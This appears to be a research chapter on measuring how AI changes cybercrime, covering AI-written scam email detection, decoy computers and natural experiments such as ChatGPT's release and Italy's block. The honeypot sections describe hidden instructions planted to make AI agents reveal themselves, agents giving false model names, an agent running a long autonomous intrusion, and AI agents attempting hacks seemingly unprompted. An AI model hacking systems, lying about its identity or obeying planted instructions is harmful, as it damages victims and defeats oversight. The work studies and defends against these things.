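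Advertising is easier to count than sales. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* reports that researchers at the security firm Sophos found that underground markets increasingly offer AI-based hacking tools. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont proposes tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI, since sellers have no reason to hide it. He adds that "advertising does not mean adoption". Sellers may also add the AI label to unchanged products because it attracts buyers, as it does for legal products.

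Job adverts may be a better measure, because an employer who asks for a skill expects to pay for it. Dupont and colleagues found developers offering to build AI calling systems for fraud, and a buyer seeking a programmer to create hundreds or thousands of Twitter accounts a day, using AI to pass the site's bot checks. These adverts show demand for people who can make AI work. Adverts could also show falling demand for the people AI replaces. Scam compounds need workers who can write to victims in English, and if translation software now does that job, recruiters should stop asking for fluent English, or stop paying extra for it. Researchers could check this in recruitment adverts going back to before 2022, and compare them with adverts for work that AI does less well, such as supplying bank accounts for laundering.

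## Detecting AI in messages and attacks

Forum posts and job adverts show AI use only where offenders mention it. The offences themselves may hold better evidence, such as the wording of scam emails and the commands recorded during computer break-ins. If researchers can tell which of these came from an AI system, they can estimate how common AI use is without relying on offenders to disclose it.

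### The Barracuda emails

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) made the first large-scale estimate of this kind in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Working with Barracuda Networks, which filters email for other organisations, they analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails that the company had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They made separate estimates for spam and for *business email compromise*, in which a fraudster typically emails a senior employee to ask for a money transfer.

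There is no record of whether a person or an AI wrote a criminal's email, so the researchers could not check their detectors' answers directly. Instead, they used emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI almost certainly wrote none of these, so any that a detector flagged was a false positive. To measure how much AI writing the detectors recognised, the researchers also generated a varied set of malicious emails with language models.

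Hao and colleagues ran three detectors, and all three showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. Using the most precise detector, the one whose positive results were most often correct, they estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise emails in April 2025.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* describes the AI-written emails as more formal and grammatical than the others, but no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of a single message, apparently to test which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Hao as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and have not changed their strategies. Part of this evidence may be circular, because if a detector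 recognises AI text by its formality and clean grammar, the emails it flags will be more formal and cleaner even if people wrote some of them.

Barracuda also says that AI probably wrote most of the email in the average junk folder. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 51% of the mail caught by one company, whose recipients were mostly in countries where English is widely spoken. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of AI-written phishing, repeats a higher figure from the security company KnowBe4, which claims that 82% of phishing emails involve AI. The two companies counted different kinds of email, so both could be right, but such percentages are hard to interpret without the error rates of the methods used to produce them.

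### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Suppose it flags 80% of AI-written emails (its detection rate) and 2% of human-written ones (its false positive rate). The flagged emails are then a mixture of the two:

**flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate**

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some patients and alarm some healthy people:

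**true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)**

If the detector flags 30% of emails, the true share written by AI is (0.30 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 36%. This is higher than 30% because the detector misses more AI-written emails than it wrongly flags human ones. The table shows how this share changes with the error rates.

| Flagged share | False positive rate | Detection rate | True share |
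|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 80% | 36% |
| 30% | 3% | 80% | 35% |
| 30% | 2% | 50% | 58% |
| 3% | 2% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 3% | 80% | 0% |
| 3% | 2% | 50% | 2.1% |

Raising the detector's false-positive rate by one percentage point barely changes the estimate when AI use is common, but can reduce it to zero when the detector flags only 3% of emails. Similarly, a few false confessions can outnumber the true ones in a survey of a rare offence.

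A bigger sample does not solve this. If researchers measured the 2% on 10,000 old emails and the 3% on 10,000 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.7% to 1.8%. That interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the false positive rate is the same for new emails as for old ones, so the true share could still be zero.

The detection rate is uncertain for a different reason. Researchers measure it on AI emails that they generated themselves, while criminals may use other models, give other instructions or edit the result. If the detector catches only half of the criminals' AI emails, a flagged share of 30% means that AI wrote 58% of all the emails. A cautious researcher can assume that the detector catches every AI email, which gives the lowest possible estimate, 29% in this example. The result can then be reported as "at least 29%", provided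 that the false positive rate has not risen.

### Why false positives may have risen since 2022

Hao and colleagues measured false positives on emails from 2022 and applied the result to emails from 2025, but human writing may have changed in between. People who read chatbot prose every day may pick up its phrases, and fraudsters who copy genuine business emails will sound more polished if those emails do. Topics also change, and a detector may make more mistakes on topics that were rare in its older examples. These changes would make the detector flag more human writing, which the researchers would mistake for growth in AI use.

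The agreement between the three detectors is less reassuring than it seems, because all three relied on the same set of old emails. If human writing has since become more like chatbot writing, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

The difference between the two results limits how much drift could explain. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI wrote none of the business email compromise messages and that the whole 14% was false positives. If the detector also wrongly flagged 14% of human-written spam and caught all AI-written spam, the true AI share of spam would be (0.51 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or 43%. Heavy use of AI in spam is therefore a solid finding unless human-written spam has drifted much further than human-written fraud. The 14% is much less secure, since moderate drift could account for a good part of it.

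Researchers could check for drift by collecting new emails that they know people wrote. Each year they might ask volunteers to write spam and payment requests on a computer without AI, then run the detectors on these emails. The volunteers would not write exactly as criminals do, but if the detectors flagged 2% of their emails one year and 6% three years later, the researchers would know that the old false positive rate no longer applied.

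Even with a better detector, researchers would have to decide what counts as AI-written. A fraudster may write an email and have a chatbot correct the grammar, or give the chatbot one line and send whatever it returns. Polishing seems to be a main use of AI in these emails, so a person probably wrote many of the ones labeled "generated by AI".

### Which emails the sample contains

Barracuda's data consist of malicious emails that its systems detected, and a filter may catch AI-written and human-written emails at different rates. Suppose criminals send 500 of each. If the filter catches 450 of the human-written emails (90%) and 300 of the AI-written ones (60%), AI's share appears to be 40%. If the company then improves the filter so that it catches 90% of both, AI's apparent share rises to 50%, even if criminals send the same emails as before.

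Wording can affect what a filter catches. In a small study of 63 emails described by Teesside University, signs of urgency and sentence complexity were critical for flagging phishing. If a filter relied on such features, the sample of emails it caught would be partly selected by writing style, which AI detectors also measure.

The percentages are also shares of emails, not of criminals. One spammer can use a chatbot to send 10,000 different versions of an advert, while another sends 10,000 copies of a message he wrote himself. If researchers count every email, AI's share is 50%. If they first remove exact duplicates, as they might to stop one campaign from dominating the data, 10,000 AI emails and one human-written email remain, and AI's share rises to almost 100%. Studies should therefore also report the share of campaigns that use AI.

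To repeat the method for another crime, researchers need records of offences from before criminals could have used AI to commit them. Email companies keep such records. To study voice cloning, researchers would need recordings of scam calls from before and after the technology became cheap, and few victims record the call.

### Decoy computers

Researchers can also observe computer intrusions as they happen by setting up a *honeypot*, a decoy computer that looks worth breaking into but holds nothing real. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that any contact with a decoy is suspicious because decoys have no legitimate users. They trace the use of decoys back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

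Decoys give criminologists a rare chance to run experiments on real offenders without a victim. The criminologist David Maimon and colleagues (2014) showed a warning message to a randomly chosen group of intruders on a university's decoys. These intruders left sooner than those who saw no warning.

The ethical argument for decoys is that the offender was already acting. Automated programs search the internet for weak computers around the clock, and would do so without the decoy. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) add in *SoK*, a review of honeypot research, that an intruder is not attacking a real computer while busy with a decoy. The argument fails if researchers invite the crime. If they posted a password on a forum and dared people to try it, they might tempt someone who would otherwise have done nothing. They would also add to the number of attempts they had set out to measure.

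Researchers must also stop intruders from using the decoy to attack someone else, which is harder with the most realistic decoys because these are generally real systems. They should be wary of following an intruder back to their machine. Some experimental decoys run code on the attacker's machine, which Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, consider a form of hacking back and so not generally usable. The machine may also be an innocent person's computer that the attacker has taken over.

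### How many intruders were AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by itself, for example by typing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up decoys to find out how many intruders were agents. They used ten internet addresses in several countries, gave the decoys names that suggested sensitive sites such as a defence ministry, and listed them on search engines that hackers use. Listing a decoy makes it easier to find for people who are already looking, but a tempting name may also change who visits.

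The researchers' first test separated AI agents from ordinary attack software. They hid instructions in the decoy's text, including one for any language model reading it to enter a particular meaningless command. Ordinary software cannot understand such instructions, but an agent may follow them. A curious person may follow them too, so the second test measured response time. The researchers' own agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. One visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and was probably human.

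Reworr and Volkov call an intruder a potential agent if it passes the first test and a confirmed agent if it passes both. An early count comes from *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, and a later one comes from the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. The last row of the table comes from Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

| Count | Attempts | Potential AI agents | Confirmed |
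|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunting for AI Hackers* | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| Reworr and Volkov, January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | at least 1 |
| Palisade Research, December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Mittelsteadt and colleagues, early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

Fourteen in 21 million is about one attempt in 1.5 million. Mittelsteadt and colleagues take the low numbers to suggest that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force. This is probably right for crude attacks on random computers during that period. Even if only one agent in a hundred had obeyed the hidden instructions, the true number would have been about 1,400, still less than one attempt in ten thousand.

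But the share of attempts is a poor guide to the share of attackers, because ordinary attack software makes repeated attempts. By December 2025, the busiest address had made 156,368 attempts, over ten thousand times as many as all the potential agents together. There may also have been fewer than 14 agents. Palisade's dashboard traces the 14 detections to seven addresses, and six detections came from two almost identical addresses, so one person could have been behind all six.

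The count also leaves out most of the intrusions that worry governments, because a group that picks its targets has no reason to touch a random decoy. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude in 2025 attacked about thirty chosen organisations. A decoy elsewhere on the internet would not have recorded it. These tests also would not detect the use of AI by a human intruder who had asked a chatbot to write the attack code beforehand.

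Newer models also make both tests less reliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that hidden instructions are generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and can reveal to an agent that it is in a trap. The lack of new detections between December 2025 and early 2026 could therefore mean either that no new agents appeared or that new ones ignored the instructions. Speed may no longer separate agents from people either. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an intrusion that Amazon observed through its own network of decoys. The agent took only 348 milliseconds to pick out a tool that offered passwords, but it averaged one action every eight seconds over the whole intrusion. A test that counts only answers within 1.7 seconds as AI might have classed it as human.

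Amazon's case shows that agents can now run a long intrusion with almost no human help. It doesn't show how common such intrusions are, because the article describes only one, on a network with tens of thousands of decoys. The article also reports that attacks on AI software rose by 800% in 2026, but the attackers may or may not have used AI.

### Working out which AI is attacking

Pasquini and colleagues developed decoys that offer something an intruder wants, such as a set of passwords, in exchange for revealing information. This method does not depend on an agent obeying hidden instructions. One decoy requires visitors to state which AI model they are using and to write a short record explaining the change they want to make. Real companies often ask for such records, so the request looks normal.

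Agents claimed to be a particular model in 95% of test runs, though in 32% they gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model. The first name they gave was correct in 76% of runs. A simple rule that skipped placeholders and names that agents often give falsely raised this to 89%.

The written record helps identify the model when the name is missing or false. Models differ in the words they choose and how they arrange them, so the researchers compared short sequences of letters in each record with samples from known models. Using both names and writing, they told 15 models apart with an average accuracy of 90%. They also identified the *harness*, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Harnesses differ in details such as how long they wait for a slow command, and by measuring these differences the researchers picked the right one of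 four in 92% of runs. When they told agents to hide their identity, the stated names became useless, but the writing still gave useful clues.

All of these were the researchers' own agents, so the results measure how well the method works, not how many criminals use AI. The method could fill a gap in AI companies' threat reports if it were used on real attacks, because a decoy can record an attack even when the model runs on the criminal's own computer.

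Turning the results into market shares would require a similar correction for errors. Suppose a model runs 1% of attacks, the method is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other 14 models. The method would then attribute about 1.6% of attacks to that model, because it would wrongly assign it some attacks run by more popular models. A real attacker might also use a model outside the 15.

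Decoys still attract AI agents, at least in experiments. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested ARTEX, an open-source attack system released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August. In 30 of 120 tests with decoys in place, ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine. But attackers may learn to recognise and avoid decoys, and the most skilled will probably learn first. The attackers that decoys still attract would then be less and less typical of the people who do the most damage.

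An attack by an AI agent may not be a crime by any person. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public logs of a web security service and found three attempts by AI agents to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. They linked at least some of the agents' activity in the logs to groups of agents that others had traced to OpenAI. A decoy that recorded one of these attempts would have detected a real attack by AI, but it would be a mistake to count the attack as criminal misuse if no person had asked for it.

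### From AI use to added harm

To estimate harm uplift from prevalence, researchers also need the attempts, success rates and losses in the harm equation, with and without AI. The next table uses 14% as the true share of business email compromise emails written by AI, and assumes that fraudsters would have sent the rest anyway.

| Success rate of AI-written emails | Share of them that nobody would have sent without AI | Increase in successful frauds |
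|---|---|---|
| Same as other emails | None | 0% |
| Same as other emails | Half | 8% |
| Three times as high | None | 28% |
| Three times as high | Half | 38% |

Each success rate is plausible for some uses of AI. In a trial with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that AI emails tailored to each person got nearly three times as many clicks as generic emails written by either a person or an AI. It would therefore help to know how many of the AI-written emails in Barracuda's data contained personal details about the target.

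Emails that a filter catches also tend to do little damage, because most of them never reach their targets. Researchers could run the same detectors on the emails that companies hand over after losing money. If AI wrote 14% of all attempts but 30% of the successful ones, AI-written emails would be succeeding about 2.6 times as often as the others. The fraudsters' skill might explain some of that difference, since those who adopt AI early may already be better at fraud.

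## Using model releases, bans and safeguards as natural experiments

To separate the effect of AI from the skill of the people who use it, researchers need to compare similar offenders with and without AI. They can do this when a company releases a chatbot, a government blocks one or a server fails for an afternoon, because many offenders then gain or lose a tool at once, whatever their skill. Researchers call these events natural experiments and can use them to study real crimes without causing any. But they don't choose when an event happens or whom it affects, so they have to estimate how much crime would have occurred without the event.

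### Three ways to estimate what would have happened

An *interrupted time series* uses the past as its guide. The researcher counts crimes each week, fits a line to the weeks before the event, extends the line beyond it, and measures how far the real counts depart from the line:

**Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃D(t − t₀) + error**

Here Y is the count in week *t*, *t*₀ is the week of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in trend. Suppose fraud reports start at 1,000 a week and rise by 5 a week. After 100 weeks, when a new chatbot comes out, the old trend would give 1,500 reports. If victims file 1,650, the jump is 150, or 10%. We can attribute all 150 to the chatbot only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed the number of reports at that time.

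*Difference-in-differences* deals with some of those other changes by adding a group that the event did not reach:

**effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)**

The groups can start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if they would have moved in parallel without the event. Whether they would have can depend on whether changes are measured in cases or percentages. Suppose fraud rises from 2,000 to 2,300 cases in a country that gets a new chatbot, and from 1,000 to 1,200 in a neighbour that doesn't. The first country's increase is larger by 100 cases, so the chatbot seems to have increased fraud. But fraud rose 15% there and 20% in the neighbour, so in percentage terms the chatbot seems to have reduced it. Before they see the result, researchers should pick the scale on which the two countries moved together in earlier years.

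When no single neighbour is similar enough, researchers can compare Italy with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of several countries. The mixture might be 60% Spain and 40% France, chosen because its fraud rate closely followed Italy's for a long time before the event. This method assumes that the mixture would have kept following Italy without the event, and that the event did not affect Spain or France. To test whether a gap could be luck, researchers repeat the analysis for each of the other countries as if the event had happened there. If Italy has the largest gap of 20 countries, luck alone would put it first about one time in 20.

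### Police action against denial-of-service attacks

Criminologists have used these methods with some success on cybercrime. A denial-of-service attack floods a computer with traffic until it drops offline. Websites known as booters sell such attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied whether police action against booters reduced the number of attacks in *Booting the Booters* (2019).

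Booters often bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, so the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs decoys that imitate such servers and record who is under attack. Collier and colleagues modelled the weekly attack totals from June 2016 to April 2019. Their model included an upward trend of about 1% a week, a term for each month of the year and another for Easter, because attacks increase in the school holidays.

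In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter web addresses. For the next ten weeks, attacks were about 32% below the level the model predicted (95% confidence interval 27 to 37%). Attacks were 30% lower for 13 weeks after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section in October 2016. High-profile sentencings had no consistent effect.

One weakness is that the researchers looked for unusual drops first and then matched them to events. About a dozen arrests, sentencings and seizures took place in those three years, so some would have fallen near a drop by chance. However, the booters' own public attack counters, which the centre began recording in November 2017, show large drops at the same times. A fault in the decoys is also unlikely to have produced the differences between countries. After police took down a booter called Webstresser in April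 2018, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

The study's best evidence comes from comparing two countries. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues scaled the number of attacks on each country so that June 2016 equalled 100, then compared the slopes of the two lines.

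| Slope of the trend in attacks | UK (adverts) | US (no adverts) |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the adverts | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Change | −3.3 | +1.5 |

The difference between the changes is −4.8. Before the adverts, the UK's slope was 60% of the American one. If it had stayed at 60%, it would have been about 4.1 during the adverts. The actual slope was 4.2 lower than that, a shortfall nearly as large as the first estimate. A British court also sentenced a teenager over another booter, vDOS, on 19 December 2017, days before the adverts began. The sentence is unlikely to explain why the UK trend stayed flat for months, because the researchers could detect its effect on UK attacks for only three weeks.

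Collier and colleagues consider an interrupted time series suitable when the event has a known date and an immediate effect, the earlier data are plentiful and follow a clear pattern, and it is reasonable to assume that nothing else caused the change. A police raid comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A chatbot's release also has an exact date, but offenders may take months to find a use for the chatbot.

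### Did cybercrime jump when ChatGPT came out?

In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) treated ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the interruption and fitted the equation above to two sets of weekly data. One covers 464,190,074 reports of malicious internet addresses on AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report computers that attack or spam theirs. The other covers 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams on Chainabuse, a site for victims and witnesses. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the coefficients.

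| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Starting level per week (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Trend before the release (β₁) | +14,110 a week | +4.2 a week |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in trend (β₃) | −16,670 a week | +10.2 a week |
| Jump compared with the projected level | 24% | 76% |
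| Gap at the end of the study | about 320,000 (6%) | about 1,180 (104%) |

Luu and Samuel conclude that the release of generative AI is associated with an immediate increase in cybercrime. In the address data, weekly reports jumped by 1.12 million, a 24% increase over the roughly 4.6 million that the old trend would have reached by the release.

The later decline of 16,670 reports a week accumulates. After 48 weeks it comes to about 800,000, some 70% of the initial jump of 1.12 million, and at that rate the rest of the jump would have disappeared about five months after the study ended. The study calls the decline trivial because it compares one week of it with the whole jump. The decline is uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from −35,300 to +1,960 a week), so by October 2023 the gap could have closed completely or hardly at all. On these figures, reports surged in the winter of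 2022 and may then have mostly returned to their old path.

Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more aware of AI scams and that defences improved. That would fit the decline in malicious addresses, but reports of cryptocurrency scams moved further above their old trend over the same months. Awareness may help more against some crimes than others, but a temporary surge unrelated to AI would produce the same decline in addresses.

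As a check, they refitted both models to allow for each week's count resembling the last. In the address data, this widened the interval for the jump to 518,000–1.72 million, or 11–37% of the projected level. For the scams, they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, since high prices attract fraudsters. The jump remained statistically significant at about 700 reports a week, but its interval ran from 58 to 1,342, and the later growth was no longer distinguishable from zero.

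The scam regression also seems to be missing about 117,000 reports. Its predictions add up to about 164,000 reports over 145 weeks, but the stated total is 281,115. The predictions of an ordinary regression with a starting level always add up to the total of the data used, and those for the malicious addresses come within 2% of the stated total. If the missing scam reports were spread unevenly over time, the true jump could be larger or smaller.

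### What else happened around that time

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Fraudsters could offer fake refunds to the many worried customers who could not withdraw their money, and other cryptocurrency users had a reason to report anything suspicious. Controlling for Bitcoin's price does not remove this effect, because price doesn't measure how many people are anxious or seeking refunds. Researchers could test for the effect by removing reports that mention FTX and checking whether the increase in reports began in the week of the bankruptcy or the week of the release.

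The website was also new. TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022) is dated 18 May 2022, but the study's data begin in January 2021, so about 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release predate the site. Reports for those weeks must have come from elsewhere, or from people describing old scams after the launch. Either way, a trend line fitted to them does not estimate how many reports an established Chainabuse would have received. Reports to a new site can also grow in bursts as partners join and journalists mention it. With only 28 weeks between the site's launch and ChatGPT's, the regression can't easily distinguish such a burst from a rise in crime. On 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end, TRM Labs (2023) said in a press release that the site had received nearly 500,000 reports since its launch, well above the number that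 Luu and Samuel analysed.

The launch of Chainabuse can't explain a rise in malicious addresses, and FTX is very unlikely to. But AbuseIPDB has a similar weakness because companies can connect their security software to it, so one large new member could add many reports without any additional attacks. Researchers could avoid this by counting only reports from members who were active throughout the period. The reports also count addresses, not offenders, and some of the reported activity, such as automated copying of web pages, may not be criminal.

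The address data include only one December, immediately after ChatGPT's release, so a seasonal rise and an effect of ChatGPT look the same, though a holiday rise should have faded by late January. Collier and colleagues could separate a Christmas increase from other changes because they had nearly three years of data.

ChatGPT's release could also have increased scams even if no offender used it. Unlock Blockchain describes a study that combined difference-in-differences with synthetic control and found that cryptocurrency assets linked to AI rose in price by at least 10.7% in the month after the release and 35.5% over two months. Rising prices attract inexperienced investors, and fraudsters could have sold them worthless "AI coins" using the same websites and scripts as before. An interrupted time series analysis would count those scams as an effect of the release, which in a sense they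 are, but they would not show that AI made anyone better at fraud.

The speed of the jump is another reason for doubt. ChatGPT gained users very quickly, but its first version only answered typed questions on a web page. For it to have raised malicious traffic by a quarter almost at once, offenders would have had to learn it and use it on a very large scale within weeks. The forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues studied show much slower adoption, with offenders experimenting, complaining and often giving up. Slow adoption should appear mainly as a positive β₃, but in the address data β₃ is negative.

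Luu and Samuel advise caution about cause and effect because data of this kind often leave out other influences. They note that a control series would help rule out other explanations, but the version of the paper they posted in May 2025 does not include one. Their results are reasonable evidence that reports increased in late 2022, but they do not provide a usable estimate of how much crime AI added.

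### Comparing with crimes that AI should not affect

A *control outcome* is a crime that AI should not affect but that other influences, such as a growing number of reporters, would. In the AbuseIPDB data, researchers could compare phishing, which requires writing, with repeated password guessing, which simple software already did well in 2022. If phishing reports rose by 24% and password-guessing reports by 18%, AI could account for the remaining increase of about 5% (1.24 / 1.18 ≈ 1.05).

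The comparison fails if the new reporters see mainly one kind of attack, as an email company would. It also fails if AI leads password guessers to switch to phishing. Password guessing, the control, would then fall because of AI, and the estimated effect would be too large.

Booter attacks are an unreliable control for studying the effects of ChatGPT's release, because two weeks later, on 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the largest booters. These attacks would otherwise seem an ideal control, since a customer only has to type in a target and press a button. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, for six weeks at most. Measured against that control, a crime that had not changed would appear to have risen by 25 to 67%. An interrupted time series of the booter attacks themselves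 might wrongly attribute their fall to ChatGPT.

Using several controls reduces the risk that an event like this biases the result. Researchers can also run the same regression on dates when nothing relevant happened. If one in five of those dates shows a jump as large as the one at ChatGPT's release, the jump at release is weak evidence of an effect.

### Comparing languages

Chatbots' fluency in many languages probably helped foreign fraudsters more in some countries than in others. English-speaking victims received plenty of well-written scams before 2022. Finnish speakers may have been partly protected because few professional fraudsters could write convincing Finnish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, apparently connected to an operation in Cambodia, that used its models to translate and write comments for a romance scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting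 malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that scammers used ChatGPT to make messages "less obviously non-native".

The exposed group would be speakers of languages in which AI improved most on older translation software. Researchers could measure that improvement for 20 languages before looking at any crime data, then check whether online fraud grew most where the improvement was largest. Victim surveys would be a better source than police reports, because people's willingness to report fraud may change at different times in different countries. Burglary or card theft could serve as a control outcome. If either also rose faster in Finland than in Britain, something other than translation was probably responsible.

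If gangs move from British victims to Finnish ones, the method counts the move twice. When 100 frauds shift, the Finnish figure rises by 100 and the British one falls by 100, so the estimated effect is 200 although total fraud has not changed. AI may also help criminals write better English, in which case the comparison measures only how much more it helped them in Finnish and misses the increase common to both languages. A new instant payment system or a national campaign against fraud could distort a comparison that relies on a single country, but would matter less in one that covers 20.

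### Italy's block on ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from about the end of March until 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal information. The decision was unrelated to changes in crime, as a natural experiment requires.

Italy's block on ChatGPT affected only offenders in Italy. A fraudster in Cambodia could still use ChatGPT to write to someone in Milan, so the number of Italian victims would be a poor measure of the block's effect. Researchers would need to count crimes they can trace to people in Italy, such as attacks from Italian internet addresses or fraud by sellers on Italian marketplaces. They could compare these with a synthetic control made from countries where ChatGPT remained available.

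Some offenders would have evaded the block with a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country. IT Brew (2025) quotes an OpenAI report about a user it had banned, who was possibly using one to reach ChatGPT from China. But inexperienced offenders may rarely take the trouble. When Vu and colleagues examined visits to the seized booter sites, they detected a VPN or similar service in only 2.3% of them. (Those visitors were not trying to get round a national block, so they had less reason to use one.)

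The main problem is that the effect may be too small to detect. Suppose a tenth of the fraud committed from Italy in 2023 depended on ChatGPT, and three quarters of that fraud continued during the block because the fraudsters used a VPN or another chatbot. Fraud would fall by 2.5%. If the monthly figure normally differs from the synthetic control by 5%, nobody could detect that fall. Events unrelated to the block could also distort the result. For example, the 25th of April is a public holiday in Italy but not in Spain or France, so fewer people in Italy would have been at work to be defrauded or to file a report.

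A finding of no effect would therefore not show that even the 2023 versions of ChatGPT were harmless. The block is better suited to studying outcomes that change immediately and that researchers can count precisely, such as the share of phishing emails from Italian senders that a detector flags as AI-written. A drop in that share would show how many offenders could not or did not bother to replace ChatGPT.

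### Outages

Chatbots also fail without warning, usually for an hour or two. A single outage is too short to reveal much, but averaging over 50 of them reduces the random error to about a seventh of that from one outage. Outages can reveal where offenders rely on AI while a crime is in progress, such as when a romance scammer needs to reply in fluent English within minutes.

Banks and researchers sometimes pose as victims and keep scammers talking. They could compare how quickly and fluently scammers reply during a chatbot outage with how they reply at the same hours in the weeks before and after. If replies become shorter and clumsier whenever a particular chatbot is down, that would be good evidence that the scammers depend on it, even if none of them mentions AI.

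To measure harm from a chatbot outage, researchers would have to look at the rest of the day too, because scammers may only postpone their messages until the chatbot recovers. An outage also doesn't affect offenders who prepared their messages the night before. The comparison fails if the same data centre fault takes down both the chatbot and the victims' email, or if the chatbot tends to crash when many people are online, because the outage would then appear to raise or lower crime for reasons unrelated to AI. Since few scams succeed in any given hour, outages are much more useful for studying how offenders work than for measuring how much money they take.

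### The restrictions on Grok

A change to a model's safeguards can take one ability away from offenders without removing the whole system. The University of Edinburgh reports that the safeguards on major chatbots had significant effects on the offenders in the CrimeBB study, so the effects of changing those safeguards are worth measuring.

In January 2026 the social network X restricted the image generator of its chatbot, Grok, after users had turned photographs of real women into sexualised pictures. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then tried to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Because non-subscribers lost access first, a researcher with access to X's data could group users by whether they were subscribers before X announced the limit, and compare how many sexualised images each group produced.

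Classifying people by whether they subscribed before the announcement matters because some determined users may have subscribed afterwards to continue. Counting them as subscribers from then on would make the restriction look more effective than it was. The comparison would also be less reliable if the separate Grok app remained open to everyone, since non-subscribers could make their pictures there.

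Comparing image counts before and after X's restriction would almost certainly exaggerate its effect, because X acted at the height of a scandal. Suppose a craze peaks at 10,000 images a day and would then halve every week without any intervention. If X introduced a useless restriction at the peak, the daily count would still fall by 75%, to 2,500, in two weeks. Comparing subscribers with non-subscribers helps only if the craze would have faded at the same rate in both groups.

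Even a real fall in the number of pictures on X might mean only that people switched to another app. To check, researchers would have to look for a rise elsewhere in the same weeks, for example in visits to "nudify" websites or in victims' calls to helplines. Helplines record pictures from any source. But victims also learn where to get help during a scandal, so calls could increase while the number of pictures falls. A helpline could limit this problem by asking callers when they first learned of the picture and which service they think produced it.

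### When offenders can switch to another model

Suppose a gang commits 100 frauds a month without AI, 130 with its favourite chatbot and 128 with the next best one. If a government blocks the favourite, the gang switches to the next best and fraud falls by only 2 a month, although AI as a whole adds 30. The smaller figure is still useful to the company that makes the favourite chatbot, because it is the number of frauds the company could prevent each month by withdrawing it.

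If researchers know how many offenders stopped using AI completely, they can estimate the effect on those people:

**effect on those who stopped = change in total crime / share of offenders who stopped**

If blocking a chatbot reduces total fraud by 1% and makes 5% of fraudsters stop using AI, fraud by that 5% falls by 1 / 5, or 20%. This assumes that they had been about as active as other fraudsters, and that those who switched to another model committed as much fraud as before. Dividing by 5% also multiplies any error by 20, so a margin of error of 2 percentage points on total fraud becomes 40 points for those who stopped. And people who can't find another chatbot are probably less skilled than those who can, so the 20% would not apply to a professional gang.

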